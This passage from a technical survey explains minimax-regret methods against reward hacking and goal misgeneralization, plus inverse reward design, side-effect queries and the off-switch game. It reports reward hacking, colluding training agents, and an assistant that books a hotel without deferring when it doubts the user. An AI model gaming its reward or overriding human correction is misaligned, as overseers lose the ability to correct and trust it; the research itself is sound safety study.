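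| Worst-case regret | 75%, 25%, 0% | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The 75/25 policy earns 4.25 if the first response is really worth 5, and 3.25 if the second is really worth 4. In both cases, it falls 0.75 short of the best response. The 50/50 policy has a higher max regret than even the greedy policy, because it loses so much if the first response is at least as good as it looks. These bounds apply to the average over many uses of the prompt, since any one user sees a single response.

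### The water-filling rule

Wang and colleagues show that a simple rule minimizes worst-case regret for any number of responses. Each response except the top one gets a probability of $(\hat r_i-t)/\delta$ if its proxy reward is above a threshold $t$, and zero otherwise. The top response gets the remaining probability. Normally, $t$ is set so that the amounts by which proxy rewards exceed it add up to δ. It is set higher if the proxy rewards above that level fall short of the top one by more than δ in total. In the example, $t$ is 1.5 because the excesses, 1.5 and 0.5, add up to δ = 2, so the second response gets 0.5/2 = 25 percent.

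A larger budget lowers the threshold, so more responses receive some probability. The worst-case value policy instead divides the probability evenly among the top few responses, however much their proxy rewards differ.

| Budget | Worst-case regret | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 2 | 75%, 25%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 4 | 62.5%, 37.5%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 0% |
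| 10 | 46.7%, 36.7%, 16.7% | 33.3% each |

Solving each prompt separately is exact only if the policy's responses to one prompt can change without affecting its responses to the others. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training can only approximate these probabilities.

### A bonus for neglected responses

Nobody can list all possible responses to a prompt, so Wang and colleagues turn the rule into a change to the reward. Minimizing the maximum regret has the same effect as adding a bonus of δ to the response with the highest $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$, which is one that scores well but that the policy rarely gives. Under the greedy policy in the example, the three responses have values of 1, 2 and 0, so the second gets the bonus. Its reward rises from 2 to 4, above the first response's 3, and training shifts probability toward it. When the policy gives the first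 response 75% of the time and the second 25%, their values tie at 1.5.

The response that deserves the bonus may not be among the few that the algorithm samples. The final version therefore spreads the bonus smoothly:

$$\text{bonus}_i=\delta\,\frac{e^{(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(\hat r_j-\delta\pi_j)/T}}$$

A lower temperature $T$ concentrates the bonus on the leading candidates, which is closer to the exact rule but harder to estimate from a sample. The algorithm estimates the sum from 16 sampled responses per prompt and rescales their probabilities within that group, because the probability of any complete response is tiny. It adds the bonus to the proxy reward and then proceeds with GRPO, a standard training algorithm, with little extra computation. The budget grows as the policy moves away from the initial model, since the reward model is likely to be less reliable there.

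### What the experiment measured

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with 0.5 billion parameters, on prompts from a public dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. The proxy was a reward model with about 184 million parameters. The judge was a larger reward model that never supplied the training reward. The proxy and the judge agreed on 85.7 percent of 5,000 pairs of responses. The table shows each method's peak improvement over the initial model, as scored by the judge and averaged over five random seeds.

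| Method | Peak held-out reward | Proxy reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, spread bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Worst-case regret, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble average minus disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Worst-case regret clearly did better than worst-case value. Its advantage over the standard methods depended on the version of the bonus, and the simpler version scored below both GRPO and PPO. The ensembles may have scored low partly because each of their five reward models was smaller than the single proxy.

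The judge is a reward model too, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer the responses. The judge also wasn't fully independent, because it had labeled the 20,000 pairs used to fine-tune the proxy and the researchers used it to tune their method's settings. Each score is the highest point on a curve, and a developer would need a similar judge to know when to stop. In every run, the researchers also turned off the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so they did not test whether the bonus beats a well-tuned penalty.

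### When the proxy ranks responses correctly

Wang and colleagues explain the gap between the two cautious methods with a theorem. If the proxy ranks all responses to a prompt correctly, even if its scores are too high or too low, the worst-case regret policy has at least as much true expected reward as the worst-case value policy with the same budget. It also gives at least as much total probability to the $k$ best responses, for any $k$.

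In the example, if the true rewards are 3, 2 and 0, the greedy policy earns 3, the regret policy 2.75 and the value policy 2.5. When the ranking is correct, the greedy policy does best because the top-ranked response is the best one. The theorem therefore compares two cautious policies in a case where caution isn't needed.

If the proxy ranks the first two responses in the wrong order and their true rewards are 2 and 3, the ranking of the policies reverses. The greedy policy earns 2, the regret policy 2.25 and the value policy 2.5. The total error is 2, which is within the budget. The main experiment lies between these cases, since its proxy disagreed with the judge on about one pair in seven.

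The researchers also tried a weaker and a stronger proxy. With the weaker one (73.6 percent agreement), over-optimization was more severe and the methods' results differed more. With the stronger one (95.2 percent agreement), the results were similar because the proxy had little error to guard against.

A second argument for regret holds even if the ranking is wrong. If all the plausible policies give some response equally often, an error in that response's reward lowers worst-case value but leaves regret unchanged, like the unavoidable storage penalty in the disk example. Wang and colleagues derive guarantees from this, but they are upper limits on the loss, so a better guarantee doesn't ensure a better result.

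### Proxies that only correlate with the truth

The error budget limits how far the proxy can be from the truth for each prompt. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume only that the proxy and the true reward have correlation ρ over the reference policy's behavior, so the true reward could be anything for behavior that policy never shows. Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan proposed this assumption in 2025. They define reward hacking as getting less true reward than the reference policy after training on such a proxy.

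Liu and colleagues maximize worst-case value over all rewards with the assumed correlation. If $R$ is the proxy reward, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, this means maximizing

$$\rho\,\mathbb E_\pi[R]-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb E_\pi[R]^2}$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. The last square root is the part of that movement that the proxy reward doesn't explain, and the adversary chooses a true reward that penalizes this part.

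Suppose the reference policy gives four responses equally often, with proxy rewards of 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the assumed correlation ρ is 0.6. A policy that always gives the first response has $\chi^2=3$ and a worst-case value of 0.6 − 0.8 × √2 = −0.53. A policy that gives each of the first two responses half the time has the same expected proxy reward, but its $\chi^2$ is 1 and its worst-case value is 0.6. The reference policy scores 0, so the second policy is sure to improve on it if the assumed correlation is right. The first policy could do worse than the reference policy, because the proxy rewards give no basis for choosing the first response over the second.

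The experiments compared this method with ORPO, Laidlaw and colleagues' method, which penalizes $\chi^2$ directly. Four of the five tasks were simulations. In the fifth, a reward model with 70 million parameters was the proxy for one with 8 billion. All scores are relative to the reference policy.

| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, worst-case method | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, worst-case method |
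|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Blood glucose control | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Robustness lowered the true reward in three of the five tasks. For the language model, it reduced the improvement over the reference policy by about a third. The raw true-reward scores rose by 0.54 with ORPO, 0.35 with the worst-case method and 0.15 with an ensemble.

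The worst-case method earned more true reward than ORPO in the pandemic and glucose tasks, and in the pandemic task ORPO earned less than the reference policy. Most of this advantage seems to come from better estimates of how far the policy has moved. When Liu and colleagues trained ORPO's estimation network for as long as the worst-case method's, ORPO's true reward reached 1.18 in the pandemic task and 6,300 in the glucose task.

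The worst-case scores are calculated, not observed losses. The enormous negative scores arise because the correlation provides almost no information about behavior that the reference policy rarely shows. All five worst-case scores for the new method are also below zero, although keeping the reference policy would have guaranteed zero, so the training algorithm didn't find the best policy for its own objective.

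The results also depend heavily on the assumed correlation. In the glucose task, the raw true reward was −169,300 with an assumed correlation of 0.1 and −33,300 with 0.8, while the reference policy scored −79,700. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results at low correlations to too much caution. But caution alone should have kept the policy close to the reference policy, so the training algorithm probably performed poorly here too.

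Ruling out implausible rewards can reduce the loss of true reward. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars, the adversary can change only the weights. With this restriction, true reward in the traffic task recovered from 12.70 to 16.46. The guarantee weakened when the true reward used a feature that the system had not considered, with the worst case over weighted sums falling from 0.20 to −0.12.

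Liu and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, applying minimax regret to the correlation ρ. For each possible ρ, the system would compare a policy's worst-case value with the best value any policy could achieve at that ρ. It would then choose the policy whose largest gap is smallest.

### An adversary that chooses preferences

Even with accurate reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, a developer doesn't know how each user would weigh them. One solution is to train a single model that takes the weights in its prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Developers usually draw the training weights from a fixed distribution, which may include too few of the combinations that are hardest to satisfy. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) found in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that near-even weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness but badly for humor and helpfulness.

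The MAESTRO method chooses the reward weights adversarially. It draws them from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters determine whether most draws are balanced or favor one objective. After each batch of responses, the algorithm adjusts these parameters to favor the weights that give the current policy the lowest reward, then trains the policy on weights drawn from the new distribution. Using a whole distribution prevents training from jumping between single worst cases.

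Lee and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model and measured the weighted reward under a range of preferences. Bone Soups, which trains one model per objective and merges them, was the strongest competing method on most measures.

| Objectives | Worst-served preference, MAESTRO | Worst-served preference, Bone Soups | Average, MAESTRO | Average, Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless and helpful | 0.760 | 0.407 | 1.320 | 1.124 |
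| Humorous and helpful | 1.084 | 0.665 | 1.505 | 1.232 |
| Good and faithful summaries | −0.282 | −0.184 | 0.604 | 0.645 |

In the two assistant tasks, training on the worst-served preferences also raised the average. In the summary task, MAESTRO did worse on both measures. Lee and colleagues explain that the two reward models scored summaries almost independently, so the objectives conflicted little.

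MAESTRO's adversary uses worst-case value, which can focus training on users whose reward cannot be improved. Suppose a user who wants only humor gets a reward of 1, the most any policy could achieve, and a user who wants only helpfulness gets 2 out of a possible 3. Worst-case value would focus training on the first user, while regret would focus it on the second, whose reward can still rise. But computing regret requires knowing the best achievable reward for each set of weights. In these experiments, training a separate model for each of 11 sets took about 102 GPU-hours, compared with 9 for MAESTRO.

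The adversary also changes only the weights and treats the reward models as correct. When Lee and colleagues scored the same harmless and helpful responses with reward models not used in training, MAESTRO kept its lead, but the scores of another method, Rewards-in-Context, fell sharply. That method had apparently learned to score well on its particular reward models rather than to meet the objectives they were meant to measure.

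## Rare training situations and the learning of wrong goals

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its training reward is correct, like the mouse that runs to the corner where the cheese usually was in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to demonstrate this failure experimentally. An agent misgeneralizes when it keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

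Minimax regret can also help here. In preference elicitation, the system doesn't know the utility function, so it considers the worst case over every one that is still feasible. In this setting, the designer knows the reward function and considers the worst case over every situation the system might face. Researchers call these situations levels, and a policy's max regret is its largest regret in any level. This is close to Savage's original use of the rule, because the unknown is a fact about the world. It also requires less compromise, because a mouse that can see the cheese can go to it wherever it is, while an assistant that can't tell whether the owner needs the files has to choose one action for both cases.

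### Levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare the true goal with a proxy goal, such as "go to the corner". Unlike a proxy reward, the proxy goal plays no part in training. It is just another goal that would explain most of the behavior that training rewards. They classify levels by whether pursuing the proxy goal can reduce the true reward:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Any maze with the cheese in the corner is an example.
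- A level is *C*-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than *C* short of the best possible true reward. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are examples.

If walls completely enclose the cheese, the maze is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is, because every policy earns nothing.

Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. The risk of learning the wrong goal is greatest when α is close to 0, and the harm is greatest when β is close to 1.

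### What near-optimal training allows

Training rarely finds the very best policy, so suppose it stops at any policy within ε of the best. Let $V(\pi;\Lambda)$ be the policy's average reward over levels drawn from distribution Λ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $V^*(\Lambda)$ be the highest average any policy can achieve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy π is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies

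$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}})\ge V^*(\Lambda_{\text{train}})-\varepsilon,\qquad V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})<V^*(\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})-\beta C$$

A policy that always pursues the proxy goal loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in distinguishing levels, so its average training loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance. The theorem shows that expected-value training can accept such a policy, but does not show that it will.

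Minimax regret rules this out. If a policy's max regret is within ε of the smallest possible, then for every distribution Λ over the modeled levels,

$$V(\pi;\Lambda)\ \ge\ V^*(\Lambda)-\varepsilon$$

The proof assumes that the policy can observe the level. A single policy can then act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible max regret is zero. Any policy whose max regret is within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore on average over any mixture of levels. Conversely, a policy within ε of the best under every distribution has a max regret of at most ε. If the adversary that looks for the worst levels can miss the true maximum by up to η, the guarantee weakens to ε + η.

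Suppose reaching the cheese is worth 0.8 in every maze, and training stops once average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible. The cheese is away from the corner in 0.1 percent of training mazes and 90 percent of deployment mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses an average of 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008 in training, well within the 0.01 limit. In deployment, it loses an average of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Its maximum regret is 0.8, far above the 0.01 that minimax regret would allow. Expected-value training would reject this mouse only if the cheese were away from the corner in more than 1.25 percent of training mazes.

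The guarantee is weaker when the policy can't observe everything that matters. The disk-space assistant, for example, can't see whether the owner needs the files. If it doesn't randomize, the lowest maximum regret it can achieve is 3, by moving the files. If every owner in deployment has no use for the files, moving them is 3 worse than deleting them, which is still within the guarantee.

Unavoidable regret can also stop learning too early, as Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Suppose some folders have a label proving that nobody needs them. Moving those folders has a regret of 3, no more than the assistant must already accept elsewhere, so minimax regret gives it no reason to learn to delete them. Their refinement keeps the minimax regret guarantee but continues to improve the policy in the remaining levels.

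### Tests in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested regret-based environment design, a training method that Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). An adversary looks for levels where the current policy has high regret, and the policy trains on those levels. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary gains by choosing mazes where the cheese is away from the corner.

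The experiments compared three ways to choose training levels:

1. Domain randomization draws them from a fixed distribution, so it maximizes expected value.
2. Prioritized level replay samples levels from the same distribution but keeps those with the highest regret in a buffer, and trains the policy only on levels from the buffer.
3. ACCEL also makes random edits to levels in the buffer, such as adding a wall. In the main experiments, these edits could produce variations of a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

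The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 percent, then tested each policy on distinguishing levels.

| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Share at which domain randomization worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

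In the third world, each chest took one key to open. Ordinary training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense. The test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, and a policy that had learned to collect keys for their own sake wasted time on keys it didn't need.

Regret-based training succeeded with fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner world, every version worked when 1 percent of training levels were distinguishing, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was highly robust in all three worlds at every share above zero, even one level in 100,000. The policies that failed still did well in ordinary levels but went to the corner or the dish in the test levels, so they were capable and had learned the wrong goal.

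More training helped domain randomization only a little. In the dish world, domain randomization eventually worked at a share of 0.1 percent. At lower shares, it still performed worse after 1.5 billion training steps than most of the regret-based methods had after 200 million.

The thresholds in the table depend on how prominent the wrong goal is. The dish took up six channels of the mouse's visual input and the cheese only one. When the researchers gave the dish a single channel too, even domain randomization was fairly robust at low shares. Brown and Young (2026) studied this effect more broadly in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach objects such as a red cross, then offered them pairs of other objects. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than color did. When agents trained on one goal and then another, they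 still favored features of the first goal, even those the second goal lacked. If this also holds for regret-based training, using it only late in training may not remove a wrong goal the agent learned earlier.

### Estimating the regret

Computing exact regret requires knowing the best possible reward in each level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could compute it for their small mazes by searching through the possible routes. For comparison, they also tested an estimate that doesn't require knowing the best possible reward. It subtracts what the current policy earns in a level from the highest reward the agent has ever earned there.

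With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in the keys-and-chests world. Suppose the agent could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is zero even though it missed two chests, so the adversary has no incentive to keep the level. The estimate is too low in the distinguishing levels, which matter most, because chests are scarce there and the agent rarely gets a high reward by chance.

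Dennis and colleagues' original system, PAIRED, estimates regret by training a second agent and subtracting the first agent's reward from the second's. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that agents in this system learned to collude. The adversary found a way to tell the two agents apart, though the researchers never fully worked out how. An adversary that can do this may be able to widen the gap between the agents' rewards without finding a real weakness in the first agent.

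Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that current estimates of regret fail to identify challenging levels. Their new estimate identifies them better and, combined with a new level generator, outperforms existing methods, especially in large environments. They measured generalization as a whole, so the method's effect on goal misgeneralization is still unknown.

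Other researchers avoid estimating regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) favors levels the agent solves some of the time but has not mastered. This seems a poor way to expose a wrong goal. A mouse that reliably runs to the corner almost never reaches cheese placed elsewhere, so mazes with the cheese elsewhere would get low priority despite their high regret.

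### Levels the adversary cannot find

Regret-based training also fails if the adversary never finds a distinguishing level. When the training distribution contained no such levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) applies minimax regret to models that may face a reweighted version of their training data. Reweighting has the same limit, because it can make rare cases common but can't add missing ones.

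*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows formally how training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation, but pursuing the second leads to bad results by the standard of the first in some other situation. If training guarantees only that the agent is capable and acts optimally in the training situations, it may produce an agent that pursues the second goal. Regret can't reveal which goal the agent has learned, because it is zero in every training situation.

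A designer therefore needs a simulator or generative model that covers far more situations than ordinary training data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable AI systems to be better adversaries too, which would help find the rare levels as agents improve.

### Why worst-case value fails

An adversary that minimizes the agent's reward, instead of maximizing its regret, can choose a maze where walls enclose the cheese rather than just moving the cheese away from the corner. Every policy earns zero in that maze, so every policy has a worst-case value of zero, and maximin does not favor a policy that reaches the cheese in other mazes over one that ignores it. Maximizing regret avoids this problem because, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains, regret is low both in levels that are too easy and in levels that nobody can solve.

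Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested maximin versions of their methods in two of the worlds. For most training distributions in the corner world, about 80 percent of the levels in the adversary's buffer were unsolvable, compared with about 18 percent of ordinary training mazes. The resulting policies performed badly even in ordinary levels, probably because they rarely received reward to learn from.

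Regret has a different weakness because it does not distinguish a missed benefit from harm. If doing nothing has a utility of 0, clearing the cache has a regret of 9 for an owner with no use for the files, but still leaves that owner better off. Moving the files has a regret of only 2 for an owner who needs them, but leaves that owner worse off.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, make this criticism of work that measures performance against the optimum, and include Abdel Sadek and colleagues' study among their examples. They propose two other reference points. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is the value of a simple course of events unrelated to what people want, roughly a world without the benefits that people have built up. Performance $V$ is catastrophic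 to degree η, between 0 and 1, if

$$V\le V^{\emptyset}-\eta\,(V^{\emptyset}-V^{\perp})$$

In the grid-world example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has lost half the benefit. A small enough bound on regret still limits harm if doing nothing is an available policy, but a larger regret could mean either a missed opportunity or a disaster.

### When the reward is unreliable in rare situations

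Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that it may not be. Designers are most likely to overlook situations they rarely see. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), for instance, a designer who has never tested a robot near lava writes a reward that doesn't penalize driving through it. Reward models for language models also tend to be less reliable for unusual responses.

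Regret-based training can worsen the effect of an error in the reward. Suppose the reward comes from a detector that mistakes yellow sponges for cheese, and a sponge appears in one maze in a thousand. A mouse that ignores sponges loses almost no average reward, so expected-value training may not change its behavior. But its measured regret is high in mazes with sponges, so the adversary selects those mazes, and training teaches the mouse to fetch sponges.

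Elicitation could help by treating the reward in these situations as uncertain and asking a person about it. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that chooses where to ask. The system has a probability distribution $P$ over reward functions and a set of environments it can build. It repeats three steps:

1. For each environment $T$, find the policy with the lowest expected regret under $P$.
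2. Choose the environment where that lowest expected regret is highest, and ask an expert to demonstrate the task there.
3. Update $P$ using the demonstration.

The second step solves

$$\max_{T}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{r\sim P}\,[\,G_r(\pi;T)\,]$$

where $G_r(\pi;T)$ is the regret of policy π in environment $T$ under reward function $r$. Because the lowest expected regret is also the value of perfect information, the system asks for a demonstration where knowing the reward would be most valuable. The method therefore combines a worst case over situations with an average over reward functions. If the quantity falls to zero, the policy that is best for the average reward function is optimal in every environment in the set, provided $P$ includes the true reward.

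In one test, a maze had three goal squares and several strips of lava, and the system could move obstacles but not the goals or the lava. An expert in a fixed maze always went to the nearest goal, so the demonstrations revealed nothing about the other two. The system located all three goals by blocking routes, in three rounds of two demonstrations each. Random mazes did not reveal all the goals, partly because some of the mazes were unsolvable.

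A version for larger problems had mixed results. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert, it scored 71 in new continuous mazes, compared with 53 when the system chose the demonstration mazes at random and 52 when it used only one maze. In simulated robot control, it scored higher than random selection on one task (69 against 53) but slightly lower on two others.

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), Jerry He and Anca Dragan ask the designer for a reward function instead of a demonstration. Their system searches for environments where the current reward leads to high regret and prompts the designer to specify a reward for each one. It found edge cases in which the original reward produced undesirable behavior. He and Dragan note that the method needs a realistic distribution of environments to search and has no formal guarantee of finding the edge cases.

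## Asking or deferring before a harmful action

Even a thorough search for difficult training situations will miss some, and the system will first encounter these in deployment. It can then act, hold back or consult a person. Consulting is a form of elicitation with a short query, such as "May I do this?" A system that asks still makes its own choice after hearing the answer, while a system that defers lets the person decide. The difference matters when the system doubts the person's judgment.

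### Permission for side effects

A robot that crosses a building to turn off a switch may dirty a carpet, move boxes or open doors on the way. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) studies which of these side effects the robot should ask about. It describes the world as a list of features, such as the state of the carpet or the position of a box. The robot knows it may change some features and must leave others alone. It doesn't know what the user wants for the rest, so it leaves those alone until the user gives permission.

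Many unknown features are not worth asking about. To find the ones that are, the robot plans as though it could change every unknown feature, then forbids features that the plan changes and plans again. It repeats this until it finds no new features. The resulting plans are the dominating policies, each of which is best under some combination of permissions. The robot does not need to ask about a feature that no dominating policy changes, such as the position of a box that none of them moves.

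The routes below follow their example, with illustrative values and an added detour that changes nothing.

| Route | What it changes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Over the carpet | Carpet | 8 |
| Through the door, moving box 1 | Door, box 1 | 6 |
| Through the door, moving box 2 | Door, box 2 | 5 |
| Through the door, around the boxes | Door | 4 |
| Long detour | Nothing | 0 |

Suppose the robot may interrupt the user once, to ask about two features. The max regret of a pair is the most the robot could lose by asking about that pair instead of another, over all the changes the user might permit. If the robot asks about the carpet and the door, the worst case is that the user forbids changing the carpet but would allow the other changes. The robot then takes the route worth 4, although asking about the door and box 1 would have let it take the route worth 6, so the regret is 2. Asking about the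 door and box 1 could lose 8, because the carpet might be the only thing the user doesn't mind the robot changing. Asking about the carpet and a box could lose 6. The robot should ask about the carpet and the door because that pair has the lowest max regret.

Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm on 1,500 random grids, each with ten carpets that the user might want to keep clean. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and took much less time when the questions were long. A greedy method did nearly as well on short questions, but fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. The researchers also measured expected regret after giving each carpet a probability that the robot was free to dirty it. The minimax regret questions still did better than the greedy ones unless that probability was close to 0 or 1.

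This method's safety comes from the permission rule. Minimax regret only selects the question, so Zhang and colleagues can approximate it roughly without putting the user at risk. However, the rule protects only the listed features, so a robot with no feature for the cat can't ask whether the cat will escape through the open door.

The rule can also leave the robot with no permitted action if every route changes an unknown feature. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) addresses this case with an algorithm that asks about as few features as possible to find a safe policy or prove that none exists.

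### A written reward as evidence

A reward function that a designer has written is also an answer, but only about the situations the designer had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* turns this into a probability model. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote, $w$ a candidate for the true weights, and $\tilde\phi$ the average features of the behavior that $\tilde w$ produces in the training environment. The model assumes that

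$$P(\tilde w\mid w)\ \propto\ e^{\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi}$$

where a higher β means a more skilled designer. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over the true weights. If the training environment contains no lava, the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever the designer writes. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about lava, even if it sets the weight of lava to zero.

In the 2017 experiments, the training maps contained dirt and grass but no lava, which covered 5 percent of each test map. A robot that took the reward literally often drove into the lava. One that used inverse reward design and planned cautiously mostly avoided it, even when it had only raw sensor readings. Both robots did worse when a classifier had first sorted the terrain into dirt, grass and target, because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as the target.

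The cautious planning was essential because a planner that maximizes expected reward uses only the average weights. Suppose driving through lava saves the robot travel time worth 2 units of reward, and the weight of lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. Crossing is then worth −8, 2 or 12, an average of 2, so the robot crosses, just as it would if it knew the weight was 0. The researchers instead planned for the worst of the weights they sampled, which keeps the robot out of the lava.

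The same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold, so they recommended asking the designer follow-up questions. In the lava example, a perfect answer is worth about 2.67 on average. Without a question, minimax regret would send the robot through the lava, because crossing can lose at most 8 and going around can lose 12. The maximum regret of asking is only the penalty for the question.

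Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) developed such questions in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, Alice wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her reward function penalizes only price and layovers, but it picks the right flight in her test, a $7 nonstop, so she doesn't notice that she forgot about overnight flights. The system then asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. Both flights are worse than the one she wanted, but her choice reveals a preference that her original reward function left out.

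In simulations, after as few as five questions, choosing among a few reward functions at a time led to lower regret in new environments than writing one complete reward function. The simulated designers made mistakes exactly as the model assumed, and Mindermann and colleagues had not yet tested the method with real designers. The questions also can't reveal the weight of a feature that never appears in training, such as the lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) later combined this kind of question with cautious planning.

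### The off-switch game

In inverse reward design, the robot still makes the final decision. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when a robot would choose to leave that decision to a person. Their argument has five premises:

1. The robot's objective is to maximize the person's utility.
2. The robot is considering one action. It has a prior over the action's utility $U$ but doesn't know its value.
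3. The robot can act without giving the person a chance to intervene, for example by disabling its off switch. It can also switch itself off, for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait.
4. If the robot waits, the person knows $U$ and allows the action unless $U$ is negative.
5. Waiting is free, and the person's decision is the robot's only further source of information.

Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Deferring has 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, because the person stops the action when it would do harm. In general, the advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative is

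$$\Delta=\min\bigl\{\,\mathbb E[\max(U,0)],\ \mathbb E[\max(-U,0)]\,\bigr\}$$

which in the example is the smaller of 9 and 2. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value. The robot accepts being switched off because the person's decision is evidence that the action was bad. If the person pressed the switch at random, deferring would never beat the better of acting and switching off.

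Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision at rate $e$, deferring yields

$$0.9(1-e)\times 10-0.1e\times 20=9-11e$$

Deferring beats acting only if $e$ is below 2/11, or about 18 percent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. For adults, they assume that mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. The person allows the action with probability $1/(1+\exp(-U/\beta))$, where a higher β means a less reliable person. If β is 5, the person wrongly blocks the good action 12 percent of the time but wrongly allows the bad one only 2 percent of the time. Deferring then yields about 7.9, which is more than acting yields.

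More uncertainty makes the robot more willing to defer. But in simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

### Objections to the game

The 18 percent threshold depends on the prior. If the robot believes the action is good with probability 0.999, it defers only to someone who errs less than about 0.2 percent of the time. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives a similar example of an assistant that considers booking an expensive hotel. Its prior for the booking's utility is uniform between −10 and 90. Booking has an expected utility of 40 and deferring to a perfectly reliable person has 40.5, so the assistant books without asking if the error rate is above about 1.2 percent. Errors could arise because the user lies or is self-deceived, or because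 the assistant mishears the answer.

One reply is that an assistant should overrule a person who is probably mistaken. Neth grants that this looks acceptable if the prior is reasonable. But the game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, and the right prior over them is presumably just as hard to specify.

Neth also distinguishes listening from deferring. At an error rate of 2 percent, the assistant's expected utility is 40 if it hears the user's answer and then chooses, slightly more than if it defers. But it would book the hotel after either answer. The theorem about free information therefore guarantees that the assistant has no reason to avoid hearing the answer, but not that it will follow it.

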